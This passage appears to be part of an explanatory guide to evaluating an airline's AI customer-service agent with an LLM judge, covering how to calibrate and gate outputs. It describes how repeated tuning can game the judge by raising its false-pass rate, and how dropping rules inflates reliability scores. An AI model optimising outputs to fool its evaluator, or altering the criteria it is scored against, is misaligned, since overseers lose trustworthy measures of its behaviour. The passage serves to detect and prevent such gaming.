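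Repeated feedback can lead to the same problem on a smaller scale. When PROCTOR's Teacher rejects a change, the drafting model tries again with a record of the objections. Wahi acknowledges that a draft accepted on the third attempt may be better or may only suit that Teacher better. The airline's redrafts carry the same risk, which is another reason to allow only one.

The airline can estimate how far the judge's false-pass rate would have to rise to make the new version look better when it isn't. Suppose both versions have a true failure rate of 16.9%, which gives a judged failure rate of 21% for the old one. If tuning raised the judge's false-pass rate on the new version from 25% to about 49%, the new version's judged failure rate would be 17% without any real improvement.

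Human ratings are the best protection. After each round of tuning, people should rate a fresh random sample from both versions without knowing which version each item came from. If the judge's scores show a large improvement and the human ratings don't, the airline should discard the change or recalibrate the judge. Checking with a second judge that wasn't used in the tuning takes less work, though it may overrate the same phrases.

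Song adds that an optimiser must never change the criteria it is scored against. Song also reserves a set of expert-labelled cases for release decisions and, as with the held-out ratings, replaces any case a developer has looked at while fixing a fault.

### Making a soft predicate hard, and soft again

The safest way to make part of a soft predicate hard is often to find a piece of it that code can check. Suppose an airline's reviewers notice that many misleading refusals state the wrong booking date. Code can compare the date in the message with the booking record, so the airline can make that check a hard predicate and leave the rest to the judge.

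If no such check exists, the airline can let the judge block messages when all of these are true:

- A violation becomes final at a particular action, such as sending a message.
- The harm prevented justifies the wrongful stops, even at the unfavourable end of the plausible error rates.
- People have measured those rates on the current agent, using the same evidence that the judge sees in live use.
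- A blocked message goes to someone who can deal with it while the passenger waits.
- The agent has a fixed number of attempts.

Before switching the gate on, the airline can run it for a month without blocking any messages and have people read a random sample of those it would have stopped. At a 2% failure rate, 10,000 refusals would produce about 1,130 "fail" verdicts, and about 150 of those should be correct. The trial would also reveal practical faults, such as the shortened records that misled the checking model in Im's experiment.

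The airline should decide in advance when to make the predicate soft again. In the earlier example, a misleading refusal did 80 euros of harm and a wrongful stop cost 4 euros, so blocking is worthwhile if more than 4 / (80 + 4), or about 5%, of the blocked messages are misleading. If reviewers check 100 randomly chosen blocks and find at most one that was right, the airline can be about 95% confident that the share is below that level, and should stop blocking.

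Blocking on a predicate can stop being worthwhile because the agent has improved. With this judge and these costs, that happens once fewer than about 0.7% of refusals are misleading. To avoid switching back and forth, the airline could start blocking only when at least 10% of the verdicts are right, and stop only when the share falls below 5%.

Any change to the judge or the agent that calls for a new calibration should make the predicate soft immediately, before anyone has counted errors. Song likewise treats a model change forced by a provider as a new release that needs retesting. Until the airline has new ratings, it should send high-scoring failures to a person. The predicate should also become soft if the review queue grows so long that staff approve messages without reading them.

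A predicate that has become soft again should still count in the airline's reports, because dropping a rule can make an agent look better. In Bhardwaj's tests, GPT-5.2 had an overall reliability score of 0.949 under the full contract and 0.975 with the soft rules removed. The score rose without any improvement in behaviour, because soft compliance counted as perfect once there were no soft rules to break.
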